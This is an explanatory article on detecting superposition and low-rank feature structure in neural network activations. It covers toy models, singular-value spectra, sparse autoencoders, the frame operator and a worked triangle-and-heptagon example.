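# Detecting superposition and low-rank feature structure in neural network activations

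## What are superposition and low-rank structure?

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. A language model has one such list for every word or word fragment of the text. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, record these lists and look for structure in them, including superposition and low-rank structure. A layer with superposition encodes properties of the input along overlapping directions, which can let it represent more properties than there are numbers in its list. In a layer with low-rank structure, the lists vary, exactly or nearly, within fewer dimensions than they have numbers. Both can be present in the same layer, and the same set of numbers can sometimes be interpreted as either.

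### The additive model

The list of numbers for one input is the activation vector, written h, and its length m is the width of the layer. A feature is a property of the input whose value the layer may encode: whether a text is in French, say, or how far north a city lies. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, started from an additive model. Each of d features has a value fᵢ and a feature direction wᵢ, which is a vector of m numbers, and the activation vector is the sum

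h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ = Wf,

where the matrix W has the feature directions as its columns. If "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), a French text adds (0.6, 0.8) to h and an English one adds nothing. Only this last step is linear. Recognising French may take a very non-linear computation in earlier layers. The model supposes merely that the result enters h as a multiple of a fixed direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks do this, at least approximately, and it could be false. Elhage and colleagues give an alternative that packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z. With Z = 10, the pair 0.37 and 0.52 becomes 0.352, whose first decimal is x rounded down and whose remaining decimals are y. They doubt that networks use such schemes much, because a later layer would have to unpack the number before computing with it, and the jumps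 in the function would be hard to learn in training. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds that a small disturbance to a sum of directions causes a small error in the reading, whereas a scheme that stores values next to an index of their features can fail completely if the index is wrong. These arguments rest on plausibility rather than measurements.

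The hypothesis also combines two claims, which Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, separated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly, meaning they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the linear behaviour matters more. A feature might need two dimensions, as an angle does, and still combine with other features by addition.

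### Overlapping directions and mixed neurons

A neuron is one coordinate of h, at least in layers where an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

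Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own. But a rotation can produce them too. If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a layer of two neurons, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation vector becomes 0.71 × (f₁ − f₂, f₁ + f₂), so both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back returns each feature to its own neuron with nothing lost. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why a definition of superposition should refer to feature directions. A rotation changes what the neurons respond to but not the inner products between directions.

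Finding polysemantic neurons, however many, does not establish superposition, because they can also arise in other ways. A small network that multiplies x by y can use the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²] and approximate the two squares. Its neurons then respond to x and y together, although the problem has only two dimensions and the network has more than enough neurons. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that random initialisation can also assign several features to one neuron, even in a layer wide enough to separate them all.

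### What counts as superposition

The definition that the survey adopts comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. It needs a decoder, which is any function ψ that takes h and returns an estimate of every feature, and a score for each feature:

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ].

The score is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always answers with the feature's average. Given a tolerance ε, a set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

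1. Overlap: every feature direction in the set has a non-zero inner product with at least one other direction in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε on every feature in the set.

The overlap condition excludes the rotated pair. The recoverability condition excludes sets of directions from which no decoder could recover the features, and whether it holds depends on which combinations of features occur. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue in a plane as three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. The three vectors sum to zero, so a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the primaries are ever present, every colour has its own point. Sparsity,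 meaning that few features are active at once, therefore makes it possible to decode a layer with more features than dimensions. Because R² is an average over inputs, rare collisions lower it only slightly.

A layer can meet this definition without being overcomplete (having more features than dimensions). For example, two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane satisfy the overlap condition, even though the plane has room for two perpendicular ones. Elhage and colleagues used a stricter test, that the matrix WᵀW is not invertible. Every overcomplete layer passes this test, but the pair in the example fails it. Although every overcomplete layer has overlapping directions, finding them does not show that a layer is overcomplete.

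Prieto and colleagues then split superposition by the type of decoder needed to recover the feature. A feature is in linear superposition if an affine decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h and adds a constant, reaches the tolerance. It is in non-linear superposition if only non-affine decoders reach it. The smallest non-linear case puts two on/off features in one dimension with the directions 1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. If the two never occur together, h is 1, 0 or −1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers f₁ exactly as ReLU(h). An affine decoder can't do this because no straight line passes through the points (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

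"Linear" thus applies to two different maps. The encoding h = Wf is linear in all of these cases, but a linear decoder may or may not be able to undo it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the two by giving each feature a representation vector, which the feature adds to h, and a probe vector, which reads the feature out. Suppose the paper's example features, "cat" and "happy", add (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. The probe vector (1, −0.58) has an inner product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, so it reads "cat" perfectly whether or not the text is happy. Representation vectors can therefore overlap harmlessly, but a reading is distorted if the feature's probe vector overlaps with another feature's representation vector.

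### The original toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition. They generated artificial features, each zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to compress them to h = Wf and rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The loss was squared error, weighted by feature importance. With five features and a width of two, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept at most the two most important features at any sparsity. The ReLU helps by removing negative interference. If one active feature pushes the estimate of another below zero, the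 ReLU sets that estimate to zero, which removes the error.

In a larger version, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The shapes tended to occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with features in another. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature got with

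Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to unit length. A feature in a triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, and one in a pentagon gets ⅖. They remarked that some of this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly a quirk of the toy model. The experiment does show that gradient descent can find superposed codes. It leaves open how common such codes are in large networks.

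### Rank, covariance and sparse autoencoders

The rank of a set of activation vectors is the number of dimensions in which they vary. Researchers compute it by stacking the vectors as rows of a matrix, subtracting the average row from each, and taking the rank of the result. If the third coordinate of a three-neuron layer always equals the sum of the other two, the rank is 2. Real activations contain enough small variation that the exact rank usually equals the number of neurons, so researchers count the dimensions that hold nearly all of the variation.

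The entries of the covariance matrix C record how pairs of coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are the principal axes of the cloud of activation vectors, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. Under the additive model, C = WΣWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. C can therefore have low rank because the directions all lie near a low-dimensional subspace or because the features' values move together. For example, two features that always have equal values contribute variation only along w₁ + w₂, however far apart w₁ and w₂ are. Because covariance is a pairwise average, very different arrangements of points can have the same covariance matrix, and its spectrum can't distinguish them.

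A sparse autoencoder is a tool for estimating feature directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on recorded activations. An encoder computes a long list of entries z = ReLU(Eh + c), a decoder rebuilds the activation vector as Dz, and training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (a penalty on the number or size of the non-zero entries of z).

The columns of D form the dictionary, which usually has many more columns than h has coordinates. If h is a sum of a few feature directions out of many, researchers hope the columns of D will converge to those directions. In a comment on the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported an early success on artificial features, where the dictionary almost matched the true directions. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. By July 2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13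 million features. Scale does not remove the basic difficulty that Shi and colleagues point out, which is that different sets of directions can account for the same activations, so accurate reconstruction does not show which set is right.

### The triangle-and-heptagon example

A test case with known answers shows what each method can and cannot detect. The triangle-and-heptagon example has a width of four and ten features. Three of the features lie in one plane, which holds three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ at 120 degrees to each other. On every input exactly one of these three features is active, with the value 1. The other seven features are the days of the week. They lie in the perpendicular plane, which holds seven unit vectors v₁ to v₇ spaced evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, and on every input exactly one day is active. The choice of triangle feature and the choice of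 day are independent and uniform, so each of the 21 combinations has probability 1/21. Finally, a fixed rotation Q of the four-dimensional space, unknown to the analyst, hides the two planes:

h = Q(uᵢ, vₖ),

where (uᵢ, vₖ) stands for the two coordinates of uᵢ followed by the two of vₖ. The analyst sees 21 points in four dimensions, over and over, through neurons that will typically each respond to a mixture of triangle features and days.

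Both halves of this design have precedents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders on 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and tori, embedded in a larger space by random orthonormal maps. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week in order around a circle in the activations of two real language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

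All ten features meet the definition of superposition. Any two triangle directions have an inner product of −0.5. Two day directions have an inner product of 0.62, −0.22 or −0.90, depending on whether the days are one, two or three steps apart. Directions from different planes are perpendicular, so each plane is a block, a subspace that holds one group of features and is orthogonal to the rest. The features are also recoverable, because the 21 points are all distinct and a decoder that looks up each point scores R² = 1 on every feature. The measure Dᵢ gives each triangle feature ⅔ of a dimension and each day 2/7, which adds up to four. The example contains both forms of superposition, because an affine decoder recovers the triangle features exactly but the days only poorly. The three triangle values always sum to 1, so they vary in only two dimensions, while the seven day values vary in six.

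This example depends heavily on the rule that exactly one feature per plane is active. If all three triangle features were active at once, their directions would cancel, and the input would look the same as one with no active triangle feature.

### One plane, two descriptions

So far the day plane holds seven on/off features, b₁ to b₇, which contribute the sum Σₖ bₖvₖ to the activation vector. It is equally accurate to say that the plane holds one two-dimensional feature, g = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = 2πk/7 on day k. This feature contributes Vg, where V is a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) notes that a circle has one parameter, the angle, but spans two dimensions, so a block needs two directions to represent it. On this description, nothing in the day plane is superposed. The triangle can be rewritten the same way,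 and then the layer holds two two-dimensional features in perpendicular planes, with no superposition.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because both assign the same vector to every input and therefore give the same activation statistics. They differ only on inputs that the example excludes, such as a text that mentions Monday and Tuesday together. A feature that is only an angle has no value that represents both days. With seven separate features, the activation would be the sum of the two day vectors, which has length 1.80 and points midway between them.

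Researchers interpret real circles of this kind differently. Engels and colleagues treat the circle of days as an irreducible feature, meaning that no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. Prieto and colleagues studied a circle of months in a small network trained on word co-occurrence. They interpret it as twelve overlapping features whose order reflects which months appear together in text, since January appears with February more often than with August. They suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. In the triangle-and-heptagon example, every pair of days has the same correlation, −1/6, so co-occurrence doesn't explain why Monday is next to Tuesday, and the check weakly supports the angle interpretation. But this evidence comes from the labelled inputs and concerns why a network might have learned the arrangement.

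In the note for Anthropic, Olah suggests looking for continuity instead. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" falls between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single two-dimensional feature. This test also needs inputs other than the seven days. Engels and colleagues report that the circles they found do reflect a continuous notion of time.

A sparse autoencoder's answer would depend largely on its sparsity penalty. Within the day plane, the penalty favours seven features, because seven columns allow one active entry per input while a pair of fixed axes usually needs two. On the full activation vector, a dictionary with at least 21 columns can be sparser still by giving each combination of triangle feature and day its own column. Each input then needs one active entry instead of the two in the ten-feature description, but the resulting features match neither description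 of the plane.

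## What do singular values reveal?

Singular values measure how much a set of activation vectors varies along each of several perpendicular directions. Computing them requires only one standard operation and no labels, so researchers often look at them first. They can show that a layer uses only a few dimensions. They are much less informative about superposition, because they depend only on the covariance of the activations, and very different sets of features can produce the same covariance.

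### From activations to a spectrum

Like the rank, the spectrum comes from the centred matrix A, whose N rows are the activation vectors minus their average. Without centring, a large average activation would appear as the leading direction even though it is the same on every input. The singular value decomposition (SVD) then factors the matrix as

A = USVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, the principal axes of the data. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, and each row of US lists the coordinates of one activation vector along the principal axes. Since the covariance matrix is C = AᵀA/N, the variance along axis j is λⱼ = σⱼ²/N. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation. Researchers read the spectrum by checking how quickly the singular values fall and whether they drop suddenly.

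According to the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the k largest singular values and setting the rest to zero gives the best approximation to A of rank k or less. The squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. If the variances are 2, 2, ½ and ½, for example, the first two axes capture 80% of the variance, and no other pair of directions captures more. The theorem covers only reconstruction error. A network may depend heavily on a direction with very little variance, and detecting this requires intervening on the network.

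### How many dimensions does a layer use?

Real spectra rarely drop to exactly zero, so researchers summarise them with an effective number of dimensions. With pⱼ = λⱼ/Σλ as the share of variance on axis j, two common choices are

participation ratio = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ).

A third, the stable rank, is the total variance divided by the largest λ. If k variances are equal and the rest are zero, all three measures give k. On uneven spectra they can disagree by orders of magnitude, as two invented spectra show:

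| Measure | Variances 2, 2, ½, ½ | Variances 1, 1/2, 1/3, … at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.5 | 9 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 48 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 3.3 | 431 |
| Axes needed for 90% of variance | 3 | about 1,680 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.8 | about 3,140 |

The last row uses pⱼ = σⱼ/Σσ in place of variance shares. Taking square roots of the variances flattens the spectrum and so raises the count. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) used variances, while *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used singular values, so their figures are not directly comparable. The participation ratio is especially sensitive to a single large value. If one axis has half of the variance, the ratio cannot exceed 4, regardless of the number of other axes.

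These measures also disagree in practice. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports a stable rank of about 40 and a participation ratio of 398 for an internal state of width 2,496. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 1,131 axes. A reader who saw only the stable rank would conclude that the state has few significant dimensions, but the paper calls it high-rank.

### Separating signal from noise

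Even pure noise has an uneven spectrum in a finite sample. Suppose every entry of A is independent noise with variance s². The true variance is then s² in every direction, but the sample variances along the principal axes spread out. For large N and m, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts them in the range

s²(1 − √(m/N))² ≤ λ ≤ s²(1 + √(m/N))².

Suppose a layer has a width of 1,000 and its activations on 4,000 inputs are independent noise with variance s². The squared singular values of the activation matrix, divided by the number of inputs, then range from about 0.25s² to 2.25s², so noise alone produces a ninefold difference. Analysts treat values above the top of this range as signal.

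A real direction can still fall below the edge. In the standard model, a few signal directions each add some variance θ to uniform noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applies this model to activations. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved that a signal direction produces an outlying value only if θ exceeds s²√(m/N). With the 4,000 inputs above, θ must exceed half the noise variance. Cleaning up the data requires a cutoff higher than the edge, because directions just above the edge are so noisy that keeping them adds more error than it removes. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) uses a threshold that Gavish and Donoho derived to minimise the expected reconstruction error. For a square matrix, it lies about 15% above the edge in singular values.

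Ettori used the edge to compress networks. The procedure keeps only the axes above the edge, retrains the smaller network to match the original, and moves to the next layer. On three language tasks, it removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, a small language model, and average accuracy rose by 1.8%. Retraining can rebuild what the projection removed, so this result is limited evidence that the discarded axes were noise. The procedure sets the noise variance from a chosen quantile of the spectrum, and higher quantiles removed too much.

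The assumption of independent, uniform noise is doubtful for language models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the variances of their activations fall roughly as a power of the rank, with no obvious gap between signal and noise. The edge also stops being a useful filter in very large samples. With 10 million vectors of width 4,096, the noise range is only 0.96s² to 1.04s², so almost any unevenness counts as signal.

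A permutation null avoids assuming a particular noise distribution. The analyst shuffles each neuron's column of A separately across inputs, which keeps each neuron's distribution but destroys the correlations between neurons. The analyst then computes the spectrum of the shuffled matrix and repeats the process perhaps a few hundred times. If the largest variance in the real data exceeds the largest variance in 95% of the shuffled matrices, the neurons are probably correlated. The same comparison works for lower ranks.

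The shuffle test's result depends on the choice of coordinates. If four uncorrelated neurons have variances of 2, 2, ½ and ½, shuffling leaves the spectrum essentially unchanged and the test detects no structure. After a rotation that mixes the neurons, the same data are correlated and the test detects structure. Both nulls also treat the rows as independent samples, but neighbouring words in a text have related activations, so the nulls will usually be too narrow.

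A small sample can make activations look low-rank even when they aren't. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the spectra of a Qwen model (width 2,048) and a Llama model (width 4,096) collapse after the first 50 to 140 dimensions, and concludes that most of the activation space is semantically inert. But the measurement used 200 prompts. If each prompt contributed one vector, the centred matrix could not have had a rank above 199, so the collapse may mostly reflect the number of prompts.

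### Finding features when there are few

SVD suits a layer with fewer features than dimensions. If d features contribute to the m-dimensional activation vector h and d is less than m, all centred activation vectors lie in the span of d directions, so at most d singular values are non-zero. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, call this surprising for a large set of vectors, which is why finding it is informative. With m or more features, the feature directions usually span the whole space. Any m linearly independent vectors can then reconstruct the data perfectly, so reconstruction error cannot identify the true feature directions.

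Even with few features, SVD finds the subspace they span but not necessarily their directions. Suppose two uncorrelated features of equal variance have the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. The principal axes lie at 30 and 120 degrees, so neither matches a feature direction. The first axis, halfway between the features, has three times the variance of the second. If two singular values are equal, their axes are arbitrary, since rotating both axes together within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are close but not equal, a little noise is enough to mix the axes.

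Unlike SVD, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) does not require perpendicular axes. It approximates the uncentred activations as a product of two non-negative matrices, one of feature directions and one of coefficients. This suits layers that end in a ReLU and features that are either absent or present to some degree. It also rules out many of the mixtures that SVD returns, because the difference between two features usually involves negative numbers.

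Hänni and colleagues describe how McGrath and colleagues applied NMF to the chess program AlphaZero. McGrath's team ran 10,000 positions through the network and recorded 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, which gave 640,000 activation vectors. After trying several sizes, they factored these vectors into 36 features and drew each feature's coefficients on the board to see what it responded to. One feature tracked the diagonal moves open to the opponent's developed pieces.

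The choice of 36 matters more for NMF than for SVD. Computing one more SVD axis leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but NMF with 37 features may give an entirely different set. Finding the best NMF factorisation is also computationally hard in general, so in practice the algorithms return a local optimum. Once the number of features reaches m, NMF has a trivial perfect solution, with each neuron as a feature and its activation as the coefficient.

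### What the covariance leaves out

The formula C = WΣWᵀ shows what information reaches the spectrum. It follows from the additive model, because the deviation of h = Wf from its average is W(f − E[f]):

C = E[(h − E[h])(h − E[h])ᵀ] = W E[(f − E[f])(f − E[f])ᵀ] Wᵀ = WΣWᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. C has m rows and m columns, so it has at most m non-zero eigenvalues, whether W has ten columns or ten million. No analyst can count an overcomplete set of features from the spectrum, and for that purpose some researchers turn to the entropy of sparse-autoencoder activations.

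The triangle-and-heptagon example shows how much the covariance can leave out. Each triangle vector has length 1 and the three average to zero, so the triangle plane has a total variance of 1. By symmetry this divides equally between any two perpendicular directions, which gives ½ in each. The same argument gives ½ in every direction of the day plane. The choices of triangle feature and day are independent, so there is no covariance between the planes, and the hidden rotation Q makes no difference:

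C = Q(½I)Qᵀ = ½I.

All four variances are ½, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 4, and the principal axes are arbitrary. A Gaussian cloud in four dimensions with a variance of ½ in each direction has the same covariance, even though it fills the space and the data here consist of 21 points at a distance of √2 from the origin. SVD therefore cannot distinguish the two data sets, and a test against either noise null would find no structure. Any regular polygon on the circle with three or more equally likely corners also has a variance of ½ in every direction, so the spectrum would be the same for seven days, twelve months or a thousand years.

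Doubling the length of the triangle vectors quadruples the variance in their plane, and the spectrum becomes 2, 2, ½, ½. The first two axes now span the triangle plane and the other two span the day plane, so SVD separates the two blocks, but only because their variances differ. Stretching one direction in each plane by a factor of two instead gives the same spectrum, but the first two axes then span one direction from each plane. A gap in the spectrum separates directions by variance, which may or may not match how the features are grouped.

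### The frame operator

More is possible if the analyst knows the feature directions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, developed a theory of feature geometry around the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ,

which is the formula for C without the feature covariance. Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the line. In general, p unit vectors spread evenly over d dimensions give the eigenvalue p/d, the number of features per dimension.

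In the triangle-and-heptagon example, F has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2, 7/2 and 7/2, and its two eigenspaces are exactly the triangle plane and the heptagon plane. The activations have the same variance in both planes because each triangle feature is active on a third of inputs and each day on only a seventh. The variance is ⅓ × 3/2 = ½ in the triangle plane and 1/7 × 7/2 = ½ in the heptagon plane. This cancellation is specific to the example's design. If all ten features switched on independently and equally often, C would be proportional to F, and ordinary PCA would find both planes.

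To describe a single feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate the share of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace of F. These shares add up to 1 and, paired with their eigenvalues, form the feature's spectral measure. A day direction lies entirely in the eigenspace with eigenvalue 7/2, while a vector halfway between the planes would have half its squared length at 3/2 and half at 7/2. The fraction of a dimension that a feature gets, Dᵢ in the original toy model, is its squared length divided by the average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares. For a day, this is 1/(7/2) = 2/7, as before.

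Their main theorem assumes that the features use up all the available capacity, meaning that the Dᵢ add up to the rank of W. Every feature must then lie in a single eigenspace of F. The proof compares Dᵢ with a second quantity, the leverage ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ, where F⁺ inverts F on the span of the directions. The leverages always add up to the rank. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ),

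and because Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴/(wᵢᵀFwᵢ), no Dᵢ can exceed its leverage. If the two sums are equal, each Dᵢ must therefore equal its leverage, which happens only when wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. It follows that features with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. Features with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame, which means that they cover every direction of their subspace equally, as the corners of a regular polygon do.

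If the capacity assumption holds, the theorem explains why the toy models of superposition produce separate regular shapes. Ivanov and colleagues checked the assumption in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, and the sum of the Dᵢ was close to the width throughout. At high sparsity, the sum fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. A further result bounds the effect of this shortfall. If the sum is 1% below the rank, features whose Dᵢ is at least 10% below their leverage hold at most a tenth of the total leverage. The researchers have not verified the assumption in language models.

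Eigenvalues also do not identify a shape completely. A cube and a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) both place eight vectors in three dimensions and both give 8/3. A more serious problem for finding blocks is that the theory groups features by eigenvalue, so it merges blocks whose eigenvalues are equal. For example, two triangles in perpendicular planes give 3/2 in all four dimensions, so their six features count as one group. Anyone who has W could still separate the triangles by checking which feature directions have non-zero inner products. Obtaining W is harder, because recorded activations do not include the feature directions.

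### Spectra of language models

Published spectra for language models range from almost one-dimensional to almost full rank, and a few very large activations account for much of the difference. In many models the token that marks the beginning of the text acquires an enormous activation vector in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a vector forces the spectrum to look compressed. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all other vectors in the text. Then

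σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the large one. The reason is that σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections onto any direction, and the direction of the large vector already achieves the right-hand side. In a text of 1,000 tokens where one vector is 100 times as long as the rest, M is 10,000 and R is 999, so a single direction holds at least 91% of the total.

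The theorem applies to uncentred activations from one text, but centring would change little, because subtracting the mean of a thousand rows barely alters a single huge one. Pooling many texts does not help either if the large vector always points the same way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that its direction in Qwen3-4B stayed nearly constant across inputs and middle layers. To test the causal link, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the opening token in LLaMA3 8B. The large activation did not form, and the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

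*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows the effect across models. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and models with mid-layer activations this large need only one or two principal axes to explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers. The largest activations in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40, and models like it need hundreds of axes. This seems to conflict with the huge opening-token activation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in the same Llama model, but the difference is likely because *Model Internal Sleuthing* recorded only ordinary words. If so, leaving out one token per text can change the apparent dimensionality from about one to several hundred.

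Wang and colleagues excluded vectors of unusual length and used 10 million vectors for each type of activation, mostly from Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the outputs of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with those of feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They also measured the residual stream, the running total to which both kinds of layer add. The effective rank was about 90% of the width for the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, but only about 60% for the attention outputs. GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 showed the same pattern. Computing effective rank from variances instead of singular values would give lower percentages.

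They then tested whether the remaining attention dimensions affected the model's performance. Keeping the top 39% of the axes recovered 99% of the performance lost by deleting the attention output. The feed-forward output and the residual stream needed 95% and 97% of their axes, respectively, for the same recovery. This test is better evidence of low-rank structure than the spectrum alone, because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. Much of the compression comes from the attention layer's output matrix, which shrinks some directions far more than others. The low rank is therefore partly a property of the weights, regardless of which features the layer carries.

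To see how the spectrum changes as feed-forward layers get wider, Jha and Reagen trained small LLaMA-style models of 70 to 250 million parameters at eight widths. Doubling the width multiplied the effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1, but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, with considerable scatter. Widening mostly added directions with little variance, which they interpret as poorly used capacity. But these directions could also hold many rare features in superposition, and the spectrum does not show whether they do. An on/off feature that is active on one input in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for one that is active half the time.

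Low rank and overcompleteness can also occur together. Wang and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs had many dead entries, meaning dictionary entries that never activate, and had more of them where the effective rank was lower. They suspected that randomly initialised entries pointed largely outside the subspace that the activations use. In a dictionary of one million entries, initialising inside the leading principal subspace and changing the optimiser cut the share of dead entries from 87% to below 1%. The researchers used SVD to find the subspace, then fitted a dictionary within it that had hundreds of times more entries than the layer has dimensions.

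## When do correlated features produce low-rank geometry?

In real text, related features tend to occur together. For example, a passage that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. The original toy model used independent features, so overlap between directions could only add errors, and training arranged the directions to limit these errors. Prieto and colleagues showed that overlap between correlated features can instead help a network reconstruct them. The arrangement of feature directions then reflects the covariance of the data and can include clusters and circles.

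### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues used the toy model's autoencoder, which rebuilds each feature as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Iᵢ + bᵢ), where Iᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The term Iᵢ is the interference from the other features. If the features are independent, Iᵢ carries no information about fᵢ, so the network can only suppress the interference, using the ReLU and a negative bias bᵢ.

Correlated features behave differently, which is easiest to see without the ReLU. Measure every feature from its average, so that the biases drop out. The derivation then takes three steps:

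1. The network's estimate of the whole feature vector is WᵀWf. The best choice of WᵀW is the projector P onto the top m principal axes of the feature covariance Σ.
2. If Σ has rank m or less, every feature vector already lies in the subspace that those axes span. Projection changes nothing, so Pf = f and the network recovers every feature exactly.
3. Row i of Pf = f reads |wᵢ|²fᵢ + Iᵢ = fᵢ, because the diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ equals |wᵢ|². Therefore Iᵢ = (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ.

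The interference is proportional to the signal and adds exactly the part of fᵢ that the feature's own direction leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

In the triangle-and-heptagon example, shrinking the triangle's three directions to a squared length of ⅔ makes WᵀW a projector with −⅓ in every off-diagonal position. When the first feature is active, the three centred values are ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. The feature's own direction contributes ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 and the other two contribute −⅓ × (−⅓ − ⅓) = 2/9, which add up to the correct value of ⅔. The days do not meet the rank condition, because their seven values vary in six dimensions and their plane has only two.

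Real covariance matrices rarely have exactly low rank. When they don't, the expected squared error of the linear solution is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ beyond the m-th. The size of this error depends on the correlations. For uncorrelated features that all have variance s², Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of s²(d − m) on the error of any linear readout. With 10,000 such features in 200 dimensions, a linear decoder would lose at least 98% of the variance.

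### Why narrow layers and weight decay favour it

A network that uses the ReLU to filter interference needs feature directions of about unit length, because |wᵢ|² multiplies the signal. Its squared weights therefore sum to about d, the number of features it represents. In the low-rank solution, they sum to the trace of P, which is m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the two sums are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the low-rank solution.

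A tight bottleneck has a similar effect because it makes filtering harder. Shi and colleagues note that the squared overlaps among d unit vectors in m dimensions sum to at least d(d − m)/m. The average per feature is therefore at least (d − m)/m, which is 49 in the case above, while the feature's own squared length is 1. Sparsity reduces the interference, since most of the overlapping features are inactive on any one input, but the ReLU still has far more to remove than in a wide layer.

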